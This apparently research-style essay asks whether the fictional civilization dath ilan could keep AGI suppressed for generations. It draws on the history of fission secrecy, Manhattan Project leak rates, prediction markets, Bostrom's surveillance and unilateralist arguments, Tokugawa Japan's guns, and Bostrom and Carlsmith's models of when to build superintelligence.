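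In March both teams found that splitting uranium releases neutrons, and the French published first. Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted Fermi, who agreed to delay the Columbia papers. Szilard's friends then cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals to secure credit for being first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers.

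Joliot refused, partly because he believed in open science. His team also expected somebody else to publish if they didn't, which could cost them funding for their work on nuclear power. They thought private copies would reach Germany anyway, and they had seen a mistaken press report that Americans had already announced their result. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split atom, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and a week later the Germans held a secret meeting that led to an army project.

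Szilard had more success in 1940. He held back his own paper on reactor design and persuaded Louis Turner at Princeton to withhold one about a new element, later named plutonium. Turner predicted that a reactor would produce this element and that its atoms could be split, but didn't realise he had described the easiest route to a bomb. A senior colleague persuaded Fermi not to publish his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes graphite useful in a reactor. In June two Berkeley physicists, who hadn't seen the connection with bombs, published a result that was a step towards plutonium. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then arranged for American journals to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published about fission, without any government involvement.

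German scientists measured carbon wrongly and gave up on it, relying instead on heavy water, which they never got enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's result could conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord's account makes this less certain, because Soviet physicists published graphite's good properties in an American journal in 1940 and the Germans apparently didn't notice, though they might have paid more attention to a paper by Fermi. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study by Katja Grace, concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project on average across the ways events might have gone.

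Secrecy about fission therefore partly worked. Physicists failed to hide that a chain reaction was possible, but they later hid some of the details a rival would need. They did this during a war, when many of them feared that Hitler would get the bomb, and they needed to keep the details secret for only a few years.

### Noticing what is missing

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium atoms sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. JF Ptak Science Books says the paper was of direct interest to hundreds of nuclear physicists. In early 1942 Flerov, by then in the Soviet air force, looked through foreign journals for responses. He found none, and almost nothing else about fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet project.

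It isn't clear how much Flerov's letter mattered, because spies had already sent Moscow details of the British project. Ord, who dates the Soviet discovery of the missing names to 1940, doubts that the Americans could realistically have avoided giving this clue. The US government later gave an avoidable one through the Smyth Report, its official account of the bomb, first published in August 1945. The report was supposed to leave out the most sensitive details, but one sentence in the first release mentioned a problem that can shut down a reactor. Officials removed the sentence from the next release. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

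Dath ilan began hiding AGI before many people were writing about it, so its citizens never saw a sudden drop in published papers. It has also hidden its history. But its people can still notice that something is odd, as happens in *dark ilan*, a fan fiction by Ozy Brennan. The main character, Vellam, is a cheese inspector of average intelligence for dath ilan who can't stop thinking about a puzzle until he solves it. He notices that certain academics have vanished and that nobody publishes on certain topics, and he works out that the government is hiding AGI. He tells nobody for two years, then reports himself because he would rather live in isolation than keep inspecting cheese.

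In the secret laboratory, Brennan has Vellam find a second secret. The official reason for hiding history is to keep people from seeing how fast computers used to improve. Vellam objects that this would require hiding only a century or two before the first computer, but dath ilan has hidden everything back to the invention of writing. He has also reconstructed trade routes that the government doesn't publish, and found that ships avoid part of the Pacific. A Keeper criticises his evidence, but Keepers swear never to lie, and he realises that she hasn't said he is wrong. She then admits that the government is also hiding alien superintelligences and magic.

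The story is a joke and isn't evidence about real societies, but its criticism is good. A secret that affects computing, history and careers leaves clues in all of them, and a government that hides the clues creates more. The story also describes a sensible defence, recruiting the people who work out the secret. A tenth of the laboratory's staff arrived that way. If it had two million staff, that would be 200,000 people, each of whom could have told somebody else first.

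Dath ilan makes AGI easier to rediscover by teaching so much of the theory. The narrator of Yudkowsky's 2014 post says that his ordinary education prepared him to draw many correct conclusions about AGI once somebody on Earth mentioned it. A single leaked sentence could therefore be enough for many people in dath ilan to do the same. The advantage is that they would probably also see the danger, because they would already know why an AGI might not share its makers' goals. Joliot, by contrast, thought mostly about power stations when he learned of the chain reaction.

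### Two million people in one secret

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, is the usual example of a huge secret. Ord reports that it employed a little over 125,000 people at its peak, about one American in a thousand, and around 500,000 at one time or another. Perhaps 6,000 to 10,000 were scientists. If dath ilan's project has two million people, it employs one person in 500 and runs for generations instead of three years.

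General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, kept it secret partly by telling most workers only what they needed to know to do their jobs. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women adjusted dials on uranium-enrichment machines without knowing what the machines did. Scientists found it much harder to work this way. At Los Alamos, where they designed the bomb, Robert Oppenheimer insisted that they discuss problems across divisions, and Groves reluctantly allowed it.

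At least five people on the Manhattan Project, four of them at Los Alamos, passed secrets to the Soviet Union. They included Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall. Bostrom cites an estimate that even without spies, the Soviets would have had a bomb within another year or two.

Ord estimates that the Manhattan Project used about 220,000 person-years. It had about five known spies, or roughly one for every 44,000 person-years. Two million people working for 50 years would put in 100 million person-years. At the same rate, more than 2,000 of them would betray the secret. If leaks happen independently, the project would need to average no more than one every 72 years to have even odds of going 50 years without a leak.

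The comparison exaggerates the danger in one respect, because dath ilan has a single government, so there is no foreign power to spy for. Its people may also be more trustworthy, and they can't go home when a war ends. But most Manhattan Project workers didn't know what they were building, so the rate was much higher among those who did. Alignment researchers would struggle to work in compartments, since someone who doesn't know what the whole system does can't easily tell whether it is safe.

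Hiding that the project exists may be easier than it sounds, though the first twenty years would probably be the hardest. If a fifth of the best scientists suddenly retired, their colleagues would notice, as Flerov did. But if the same share disappeared in every generation, people would come to think it normal for brilliant scientists to burn out.

One leak wouldn't necessarily defeat the suppression. Somebody who learned that AGI was possible would still need the methods and enough computing power, which dath ilan keeps scarce. But a researcher who left with the methods would be far more dangerous, and after several generations, researchers would know much more that they could take with them.

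### What a Keeper's bet gives away

In a prediction market, people trade shares in a claim about the future. The New Critic gives the example of whether the United States will acquire Greenland. If it does, each "yes" share pays a dollar and each "no" share pays nothing. If a "yes" share costs 20 cents, traders collectively think the chance is about 20%. Anyone who knows better can make money by trading, and this moves the price closer to the truth.

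For a market to guide policy, traders have to bet on what would happen if the government adopted a proposal. Suppose they bet on whether voters would come to regret teaching children more computer science. Ordinary traders put the chance of regret at 20%. Then a Keeper buys "yes" shares until the price reaches 80 cents, and legislators see the new price and drop the plan. Such markets usually refund everyone if the plan isn't adopted, so the Keeper gets the money back.

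This works as a veto if other traders don't push the price back down. They have good reason not to, because the Keeper probably knows something they don't. Even a trader who was sure the Keeper was wrong would gain nothing by betting against the Keeper, because the plan would be vetoed, he would get his money back, and nobody would find out who was right. The Keepers would have to earn their reputation on other questions, where bets are settled.

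But everyone can also infer from the bet that the Keepers know something about computer science that they won't explain. A single bet reveals little, though someone who collected all of them might notice how many concerned computers. A character in the stories remarks that publishing a list of the bets wouldn't be very helpful.

On Earth, people have learned secrets from a market in much this way. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American charity, was preparing a public statement that AI could cause human extinction. Users of Manifold, a prediction site that runs on play money, were already betting on whether something like it would appear. *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS Wanted it Deleted* describes what happened when the Center wanted the market taken down. One trader sold his shares, which lowered the price for a while. Then another, who had seen the statement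 and the list of signatories, told two friends, and all three bet heavily on "yes". By his account, people betting the other way then put the market on the site's front page, which made it much more popular. He said anyone who recognised the traders' names could see that people working in AI were betting "yes" and mostly outsiders were betting "no".

*How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* suggests subsidising prediction markets because insiders at AI companies would reveal what they know by trading. Dath ilan relies on such markets to govern, but they undermine the secrecy it needs to survive.

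One of Yudkowsky's readers replied that blocking the proposal matters much more than protecting the secret, since the secret exists only to slow down computing. On this view, the Keepers have built up perfect trust so that they can tell people not to do something and not to ask why. In the stories, this works on Keltham, the character who describes the bet on computer science. He makes the reasonable guess that the subject damages some people's thinking, which reveals nothing about AGI, and he doesn't look into it further.

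That reply is convincing about most people, who have little reason to investigate a decision they trust, but less convincing about the few who investigate everything and are the most likely to work out how to build AGI. The veto also applies only to proposals that somebody submits for public approval, so the Keepers have nothing to bet against when a person quietly studies the subject at home.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

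To stop that person, a government would have to watch people closely. The best-known argument for having that ability comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Suppose the US government discovered this first and banned nuclear physics to hide it. The physicists who lost their jobs would wonder why, and some would work it out. A few would tell colleagues to impress them, or publish the secret as a protest against the ban. Staff at government laboratories would reveal details by accident, and scientists in other countries would find the method themselves.

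The American journalist Howard Morland published a weapons secret as a protest, because he thought secrecy protected the people who made the weapons from criticism. In 1979 he used public sources and interviews to work out roughly how a hydrogen bomb works, and wrote an article about it for *The Progressive*, a political magazine. The government got a court order to stop publication, then dropped the case that autumn after a newspaper printed similar information.

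Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely by default. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half the world's economic output for over ten years. The default is roughly the present world, where police can't prevent every serious crime, governments can't reliably solve the most dangerous problems they share, and people have many different motives, with a few willing to destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false.

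He thinks stopping all new technology would be unrealistic and disastrous, but he favours delaying dangerous inventions and speeding up protective ones. He concludes that general protection would require much stronger global governance to restrain states and extremely effective preventive policing to restrain individuals.

As an extreme example of such policing, he imagines that everyone wears a necklace with cameras and microphones. Computers analyse the recordings as they arrive and send anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. He calculates that this would take less than 1% of the world's output if it cost about $140 per person per year, a price he thinks such a system might soon reach. At that price, monitoring today's 8.2 billion people would cost about $1.15 trillion a year.

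Bostrom doesn't recommend building a surveillance system, and he explicitly gives no verdict on whether its benefits outweigh its dangers. He warns that surveillance could help a despot survive a rebellion or let a majority impose its beliefs on everyone, and that a bad world government might never allow a better one to replace it. Even an unused system would be risky, because someone could later switch it on for other purposes. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve each use, but admits that this might not work in practice.

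*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* disputes Bostrom's hypothesis, arguing that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that we needn't assume technology will keep developing. Bostrom would reply to the first point that, for some inventions, one such person is enough. The second point is more relevant here, because a society that could halt a dangerous line of research would have less need to watch everybody, though it would still need some way to enforce the halt.

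A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argued that people exaggerate Bostrom's claim, and that he calls mass surveillance necessary only for a narrow kind of threat, such as a pathogen that one malicious person could use to kill billions. This is mostly fair, but Bostrom's own summary is somewhat broader. He writes that the world would need constant surveillance to have a general ability to cope with any invention that suddenly lets individuals cause mass destruction.

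AGI might at first require an enormous data centre, in which case a government could watch the data centres and leave everyone else alone. But if better methods eventually let one person build it on a few chips, the government would have to watch everyone who owned that many. It would have to watch even people who meant no harm, because many of them might build AGI in the hope of curing diseases or getting rich.

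### Could surveillance catch research?

Bostrom says preventive policing depends on how long the forbidden act takes, how visible it is, and whether police can distinguish it from things they want to allow. Building AGI would probably take a long time, which helps. A large computation uses a lot of electricity, and a camera can record what somebody types. But thinking about algorithms looks like thinking about anything else, and much of the useful mathematics has harmless applications. Vellam knew the secret for two years without anybody noticing.

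The people watching would also have to know what to look for. If dath ilan told millions of them that AGI was possible, it would no longer have much of a secret. It could instead give them an unexplained list of suspicious behaviours, but they would miss anything not on the list, and some would wonder what the items had in common.

Bostrom proposes using AI to analyse the recordings, so that fewer human watchers are needed. A society that holds back AI and slows its computers would have to rely more on people. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 staff and 189,000 informants, or roughly one for every 60 citizens. At that ratio, dath ilan would need about 17 million staff and informants.

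Surveillance would work much better if dath ilan concentrated on chips, electricity and the people with the most relevant training. Some citizens would still think of AGI, but dath ilan could accept that and try to catch those who began to build it. Ordinary people could report suspicious work, but only if they knew what the danger was.

One reader wondered why dath ilan doesn't tell everyone that AGI is possible and dangerous, and trust them not to build it. Telling everyone would inform the occasional person who wanted to build it anyway, but nobody would build it out of ignorance, and the government wouldn't have to hide its history or explain away its missing scientists. For a society as good at cooperating as dath ilan, openness might well be safer. On Earth, it is too late to choose secrecy, because several companies openly say they are trying to build AGI.

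## Would a competent civilization keep its restraint for generations?

A ban on building AGI is much easier to keep if the people who could break it don't want to. There is a reasonable case that well-informed people wouldn't want to, even when they are rivals.

### Why holding back can be stable

People often describe a race to build AGI as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. Carlsmith thinks this may be too pessimistic. In his two-country example, you expect a 50% chance of human extinction if your country builds superintelligence first and 60% if your rival does, because you trust your own safety work more. If both hold back, the eventual risk falls to 10%.

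Whether you should race also depends on how much you care who wins. Carlsmith doesn't put numbers on this, so suppose that extinction is worth 0, a future led by your country 1, a future led by your rival 0.5, and a shared one 0.75. Suppose too that if both countries race, each is equally likely to finish first. Multiplying the chance of survival by the value of the future gives these results for you:

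| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| You race | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | halfway between 0.5 and 0.2 = 0.35 |

Each country does best by copying its rival, whether that means holding back or racing, as in Katja Grace's game with two AI builders. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Once both countries hold back, neither gains by breaking the agreement alone.

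Racing is stable in the same way, so each side's choice depends largely on what it expects the other to do. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 46% chance that its rival will. Carlsmith warns that a country that assumes its rival will race can cause it to do so.

The incentives might favor restraint even more if either country's system could kill everybody, because finishing both would add a second danger. If the two risks were independent, humanity would have a 20% chance of surviving both (0.5 × 0.4). A shared future would then be worth only 0.15 to you, less than the 0.2 you get by letting your rival go ahead alone. You would do best to hold back no matter what your rival did.

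All of this assumes both sides believe in the danger. Suppose your rival gets a new leader who thinks these estimates are ten times too high. He puts the risk at 5% if he builds first, 6% if you do, and 1% if both hold back. By his estimate, racing alone is worth 0.95 and keeping the agreement is worth 0.74, so he races. If he also thinks he has at least a 57% chance of winning, he prefers an open race to the agreement and has no reason to sign it.

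Once a careful government sees a sceptic racing to build AGI, its best response is to race too, even though it still thinks the result will probably be extinction. One sceptic can therefore undo an agreement among any number of careful governments, unless they can stop him.

### The most optimistic judge decides

The more people who could build AGI, the more likely it is that one of them is sceptical of the restraint. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who can each take an action that affects everybody. They all want what is best for everybody, and each acts if they estimate that the action would do more good than harm. If the action is harmful, it will still happen if one person overestimates its value by enough, even if all the others judge correctly and object.

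If *p* is the chance that one person wrongly approves a harmful action, the chance that at least one of *N* people does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. In one of the paper's examples, the action's true value is −1 and people's errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so each person has a 16% chance of wrongly approving. The chance that someone acts is about 50% with four people and 97% with twenty.

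The harm from AGI could be much larger than this, relative to the errors people make in estimating it. If the harm were three times the standard deviation of those errors, one person would wrongly approve AGI about once in 740 cases, but a group of about 510 people would have even odds of including someone who did. If it were four times the standard deviation, the group would need about 22,000 people. Dath ilan's secret project may employ two million, though very few of them could build AGI alone.

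People also change their minds. Bostrom and colleagues describe the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could lead to a bomb and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he told colleagues in Britain because he thought Germany was probably working on one. He later left the Manhattan Project because he thought he had overestimated the German threat. A ban that lasts for generations has to survive many such changes of mind, including some that people later regret.

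"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a "principle of conformity", under which people should be less willing to act alone when others in their group could take the same action. They can share what they know or demand stronger evidence before acting. In a version of the model where the action is as likely to be good as bad, someone who is the only person able to act should do so if they estimate its value to be above 0, but if four people are able to act, each should do so only if their estimate is above 1. People can also keep their own opinion and defer to a vote or to somebody the group has chosen. In dath ilan, everyone defers to the Keepers. On Earth, deferring to national law wouldn't solve the problem between nations, because the most optimistic nation would allow what the others forbid.

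Conformity has drawbacks too. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical reply to Bostrom and colleagues, emphasises their concession that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Much progress began with people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. A simpler answer for AGI is that societies usually recover from a maverick's mistakes, but might not recover from a mistake with AGI.

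### How low does the risk have to be?

Suppose the chance of a breach is *b* every year, regardless of what happened in earlier years. The ban then lasts *n* years with probability (1 − *b*)^*n*.

| Yearly chance of a breach | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 200 years | Even odds of failure after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 13% | 69 years |
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 82% | about 690 years |
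| 0.03% | 98% | 97% | 94% | about 2,300 years |

A ban with a 1% risk of failing each year would probably fail within a lifetime. Dath ilan's markets put the chance of reviving the dead at 97%. For a ban to have the same chance of lasting a century, its yearly risk of failing would have to be about one in 3,300.

Neither assumption is realistic. A war or a change of government can raise the risk for many years in a row, and the risk can also rise or fall over the long run. If the annual risk began at 0.03% and doubled every 20 years, as methods improved and more people learned them, the ban would have a 77% chance of lasting a century. If it began at 1% but halved every 20 years, as the society got better at enforcement, the chance would be 75%. So a ban that is over thirty times as likely to fail in its first year can be about as likely to last a century, if the people running it keep improving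 it.

On Earth there are reasons to expect the risk to rise. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could limit computing power well enough to prevent dangerous AI for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades. Many actors could develop AI unsafely, a new leader could take a country out of the coalition, and governments have no good way to check whether a rival is secretly improving its algorithms. A government that expects others to cheat on algorithms has a reason to cheat too, and that may eventually undo the limits on computing power as well.

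### What does competence change?

Calling dath ilan competent could mean that its people are intelligent, have good judgement, or cooperate well, and each of these affects the risk differently.

Intelligence without the other two would probably make a breach more likely. Suppose only someone with an IQ of at least 160 could work out how to build AGI. If scores follow the usual bell curve, about 260,000 of Earth's 8.2 billion people qualify. Dath ilan has only a billion people, but their average IQ is 143, so about 129 million would qualify, roughly 500 times as many. IQ scores mean little that far from Earth's average, but any similar assumption would give a very large difference.

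Good judgement can more than make up for this. In the case above, where the harm is three times the standard deviation of people's errors, a group of about 510 people has even odds that somebody wrongly goes ahead. If everyone's errors were half as large, it would take about 700 million people. That is probably too optimistic, because real people make huge mistakes more often than a bell curve implies. Some people would also build AGI even if they judged the risk correctly, for instance because they were dying and hoped it would cure them.

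Shared values matter at least as much. In the race between two countries, you needed to be 46% confident that your rival would hold back. If you would be equally happy with any future in which people survive, whoever led it, you need only 11% confidence. You still have some reason to race if your rival does, because you think your own system would be safer, but you have no reason to race for power. Two countries of ordinary intelligence could reach this position if they came to trust each other's intentions.

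Dath ilan also has a world government, so it has no rival states. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a national government could restrain the companies on its own territory. No international body has comparable power over states, and he isn't sure that creating one would be desirable, even if it greatly reduced the danger from AI. Much of dath ilan's success may therefore come from having one government and similar values, and a more intelligent Earth still divided into rival states might do no better than the present one.

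### Did Japan give up the gun?

Tokugawa Japan (1603–1868) is a useful comparison because it had a strong central government and few dealings with foreigners, though nobody supposes that its people were unusually intelligent. The Japanese had made and used large numbers of guns in the wars of the sixteenth century. In a 1979 book, Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, argued that they stopped after 1637 and went back to swords for more than 200 years. Kirkus Reviews (1979) called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock".

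Japanese historians reject Perrin's account. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, explains that the story depends partly on a 1588 order that told villagers to surrender their swords, bows, spears and guns. In practice, officials mainly wanted to stop villagers from carrying swords, which set the warrior class apart. Villagers kept guns to hunt and to protect their crops from boar and deer.

Villagers in Tokugawa Japan kept many guns. Enomoto cites a survey of part of the Kumamoto domain, a local lord's territory, which found that villagers had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. The 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns in 1745, and by 1836 they had 586. In Matsumoto in 1687, villagers owned more than 1,000 guns, while the warriors who ruled them had 200.

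The government did restrain gunmaking by allowing only approved workshops to produce guns and watching the gunsmiths closely. In 1653 the smiths of Sakai, one of the main centres, made nearly 3,900 guns, but by 1700 they were making far fewer. The government also forced the regional lords to spend much of their time in the capital and leave their families there as hostages. In *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, lupusyonderboy quotes an explanation of why this worked so well, which is that once the lords couldn't get guns, the government didn't need to make many for itself. The lords and the government were holding back together, as in the stag hunt, although the government had forced the lords to.

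Peace probably did more than any rule to limit guns in Japan. The country had no major war for two centuries after it put down a rebellion in 1638, so nobody had much reason to buy new guns or improve the old ones. Villagers rarely used theirs against people, even when they rioted. In the 1840s, they became afraid of vagrants and masterless warriors and started to treat guns as weapons.

Then, in 1853, American warships arrived with far better guns, and Japan began to rearm. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) uses this as an example of foreigners upsetting a stable society, though it repeats the claim that Japan had almost completely suppressed the use of guns. The corrected history still supports the paper's point. A government without serious rivals kept a military technology from advancing for about two centuries, until it met people who had kept improving theirs.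 Dath ilan has no foreigners, but on Earth, any country that stayed out of a halt could do to the others what the Americans did to Japan.

### Who guards the guardians?

A ban can also fail from the inside. In dath ilan, a corrupt Keeper would be more dangerous than any outsider. She could have access to the Basement's research and computers, and to the people who are supposed to catch rule-breakers. She could also have no competitors, so if she thought the risk was small, she might expect to rule the world.

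Carlsmith considers concentrated power one of the main ways that restraint could do more harm than good. He suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, making it transparent, and adding sunset clauses, which end a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. These protections are sensible, but some make a long ban harder to keep. Transparency would expose dath ilan's secret, and sunset clauses would give legislators repeated chances to let the ban lapse. If a ban came up for renewal every ten years and each vote had a 99% chance of passing, the chance of winning ten in a row would be about 90%.

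Dividing the decision among several bodies helps only with a good voting rule. Suppose three bodies each have a 1% chance per year of wrongly deciding that AGI is safe, and that they err independently. If any one of them can lift the ban, the yearly chance of wrongly lifting it is about 3%. If all three have to agree, the chance is one in a million, but any one body can then block AGI forever, even after it becomes safe. With a majority vote, the chance is about 0.03%, which would give the ban a 97% chance of lasting a century. However, bodies from the same society would often make the same mistake together. Voting also doesn't stop someone from building AGI without permission.

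Even honest leaders die, and their successors may want something else. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that new leaders were by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age, which suggests that most dictators fall for reasons other than aging. New technology can also change values, as when the printing press helped Protestantism spread.

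Dath ilan has slowed some of these changes by slowing technology. But if a generation grows up resenting the Keepers or the surveillance, the Keepers can't defend the policy without revealing its purpose.

### Could AGI make institutions last?

Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution with AGI could avoid nearly all of these problems. It could store its founders' values in AI systems, or even in digital copies of their brains. These values could survive for millions of years without being garbled, because computers can correct random errors by keeping several copies and using the version that most of them share.

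AI systems could also do the institution's work, and they wouldn't age or need to hand over power to successors. Their values might still change as they learned, so the institution could consult a fresh copy of the original system before an important decision. If the institution also had overwhelming military and economic power, it could prevent anyone else from becoming strong enough to overthrow it. According to the paper, a society could probably remain stable for trillions of years in this way, unless it met aliens.

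They discuss what would be possible and don't claim that anyone will do it. They also assume a solution to alignment, which nobody has yet. Holden Karnofsky has also argued that AI could lead to extremely stable societies, but he admits in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* that his main discussion of the idea was "pretty hand-wavy".

If Finnveden and colleagues are right, AGI would be the best tool for enforcing a permanent ban, such as one on certain weapons of mass destruction. But a society can't use AGI to enforce a ban on AGI research while it is still holding AGI back. Dath ilan has to rely on people until it has an AGI it can trust with the job, and by then it has solved alignment and no longer needs the ban.

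An institution may not need AGI's full help to become extremely stable, though. The authors think weaker AI, or some combination of other technologies, might be enough. They also point out that an institution doesn't have to be very stable at the start. It could secure itself for a few decades and use that time to secure itself for a few centuries. This would be like the ban whose yearly risk starts at 1% and keeps halving.

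### Does every possible technology arrive in the end?

In his "technological completion conjecture", Bostrom suggests that people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. If he is right, a society that keeps doing science can't avoid AGI forever.

The conjecture is hard to test because it has no deadline. The undeveloped technologies that Grace and Maas collected don't refute it, because people may still develop the important ones. It is also unclear how much research has to stop before the exception applies. If stopping research in one field were enough, the conjecture would hardly conflict with dath ilan's policy.

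Other critics object to the broader idea that nobody can change where technology is going. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that AI's current path only seems inevitable, partly because people keep hearing that AGI is close. That is a fair objection for the next few years, when governments and companies clearly have choices, but it is a less convincing answer to Bostrom, because his claim allows for people delaying a technology as long as they can.

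If the yearly risk of a breach never falls below some fixed level, however low, the ban will almost certainly fail eventually. But if the risk keeps falling fast enough, the ban may never fail. For example, if the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every 20 years, the ban has about a 75% chance of lasting forever, barely lower than its chance of lasting a century. A permanent ban is therefore possible in principle, but people would have to keep reducing the risk indefinitely, and no government has ever done anything like that.

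Dath ilan's ban has to last only until researchers solve alignment. If they have a constant chance *s* of doing so each year, and the yearly chance of a breach is *b*, the chance that the solution comes first is roughly *s*/(*s* + *b*). For this to reach 97%, *s* has to be about 32 times *b*. If the yearly risk of a breach were 0.03%, a 1% yearly chance of solving alignment would be enough. If the risk of a breach were 1%, researchers would need a 32% chance each year, and they would typically finish in about three years.

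## What does waiting cost, and when should it end?

A permanent ban on AGI would also prevent any good AGI could do. AI that reliably did what people wanted might cure most diseases, reverse ageing, and help prevent wars and engineered pandemics. Most advocates of restraint therefore want the restraint to end eventually. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a worldwide ban with no time limit, but Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that even they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

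### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build AGI to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation. The patient might do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon, but could die in the meantime. Bostrom rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because people who refuse to play roulette are safe, whereas about 170,000 people already die every day without AGI.

Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years. If the only choices were launching now and never launching, launching would raise life expectancy whenever (1 − *P*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *P* is the chance that launching kills everyone. *P* would therefore have to be below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives,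 *P* would have to be below 33%.

People could also wait while researchers reduce the risk. Suppose research cuts *P* by a fixed proportion each year, so that a 10% cut takes a risk of 50% down to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. Bostrom assumes that each person has a one-in-40 chance of dying in each year of waiting. These are some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

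| Yearly cut in the risk | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% | Risk now 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

When safety research moves quickly, a short wait removes most of the risk. When it moves very slowly, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, unless the risk is extremely high. The longest waits are justified when safety research moves at a moderate pace.

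The answers also depend on how people value their future. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, someone who discounts future years by 3% annually should wait 29 years before launching. If life after superintelligence would be twice as good, the same person should launch now. Old and sick people generally have more to gain from an early launch than young and healthy ones.

### Counting future generations

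Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, finds this focus on living people very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work emphasised the enormous number of people who could live in the far future. When a commenter on the paper called the focus unpersuasive, Bostrom replied that he wouldn't argue it was the correct view, but that it could be part of a more plausible mixture of views. Another commenter objected that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on a tiny chance of immortality. A third defended the focus, arguing that most people's spending and family size suggest they care much more about living relatives than about distant descendants.

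*The go/no-go model is not meant to show that a P(doom) of up to 97% is “acceptable”*, a response to Bostrom, compares two deals. In the first, superintelligence has, say, a 30% chance of killing everyone. In the second, it certainly kills 30% of people and gives the rest very long lives. Bostrom's model treats these as equally good because each person has the same chance of dying in both. But if future generations matter, the first deal is much worse, because it could leave nobody to have descendants.

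A delay of a few years deprives future generations of very little, provided civilization survives it. For them, the main danger of waiting is that something else destroys civilization before AGI arrives. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even a very long delay could be worthwhile for their sake if it made extinction less likely.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith weighs the risks of delay for both living people and civilization. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. He also assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI, or roughly 10% over a century. Even if safe superintelligence would prevent all these deaths and catastrophes, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points for civilization's survival, or about 1 percentage point for the lives of people now alive.

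Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's yearly death rate of 2.5% is too high. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.76% of the population. Bostrom gets 2.5% by spreading deaths evenly over the average person's remaining 40 years, although most deaths will come late in that period. Carlsmith's lower rate is better for a delay of a few years, but it is too low for a delay of several decades, because the people now alive would be much older by the end.

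Suppose the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting removes 5 percentage points of risk, the eleventh removes 1.7, the twenty-first 0.6, and the thirty-first 0.2. After about 19 years, waiting longer does living people more harm than good. For civilization, that point comes after about 38 years. The next table gives the best waiting times for other rates of progress. It accounts for the fact that someone who dies while waiting loses the benefits of superintelligence only if it would have gone well.

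| Yearly cut in a 50% risk | Best wait for people now alive | Best wait for civilization's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 years | 8 years |
| 10% | 19 years | 38 years |
| 1% | 16 years | 170 years |
| 0.1% | None | About three months |

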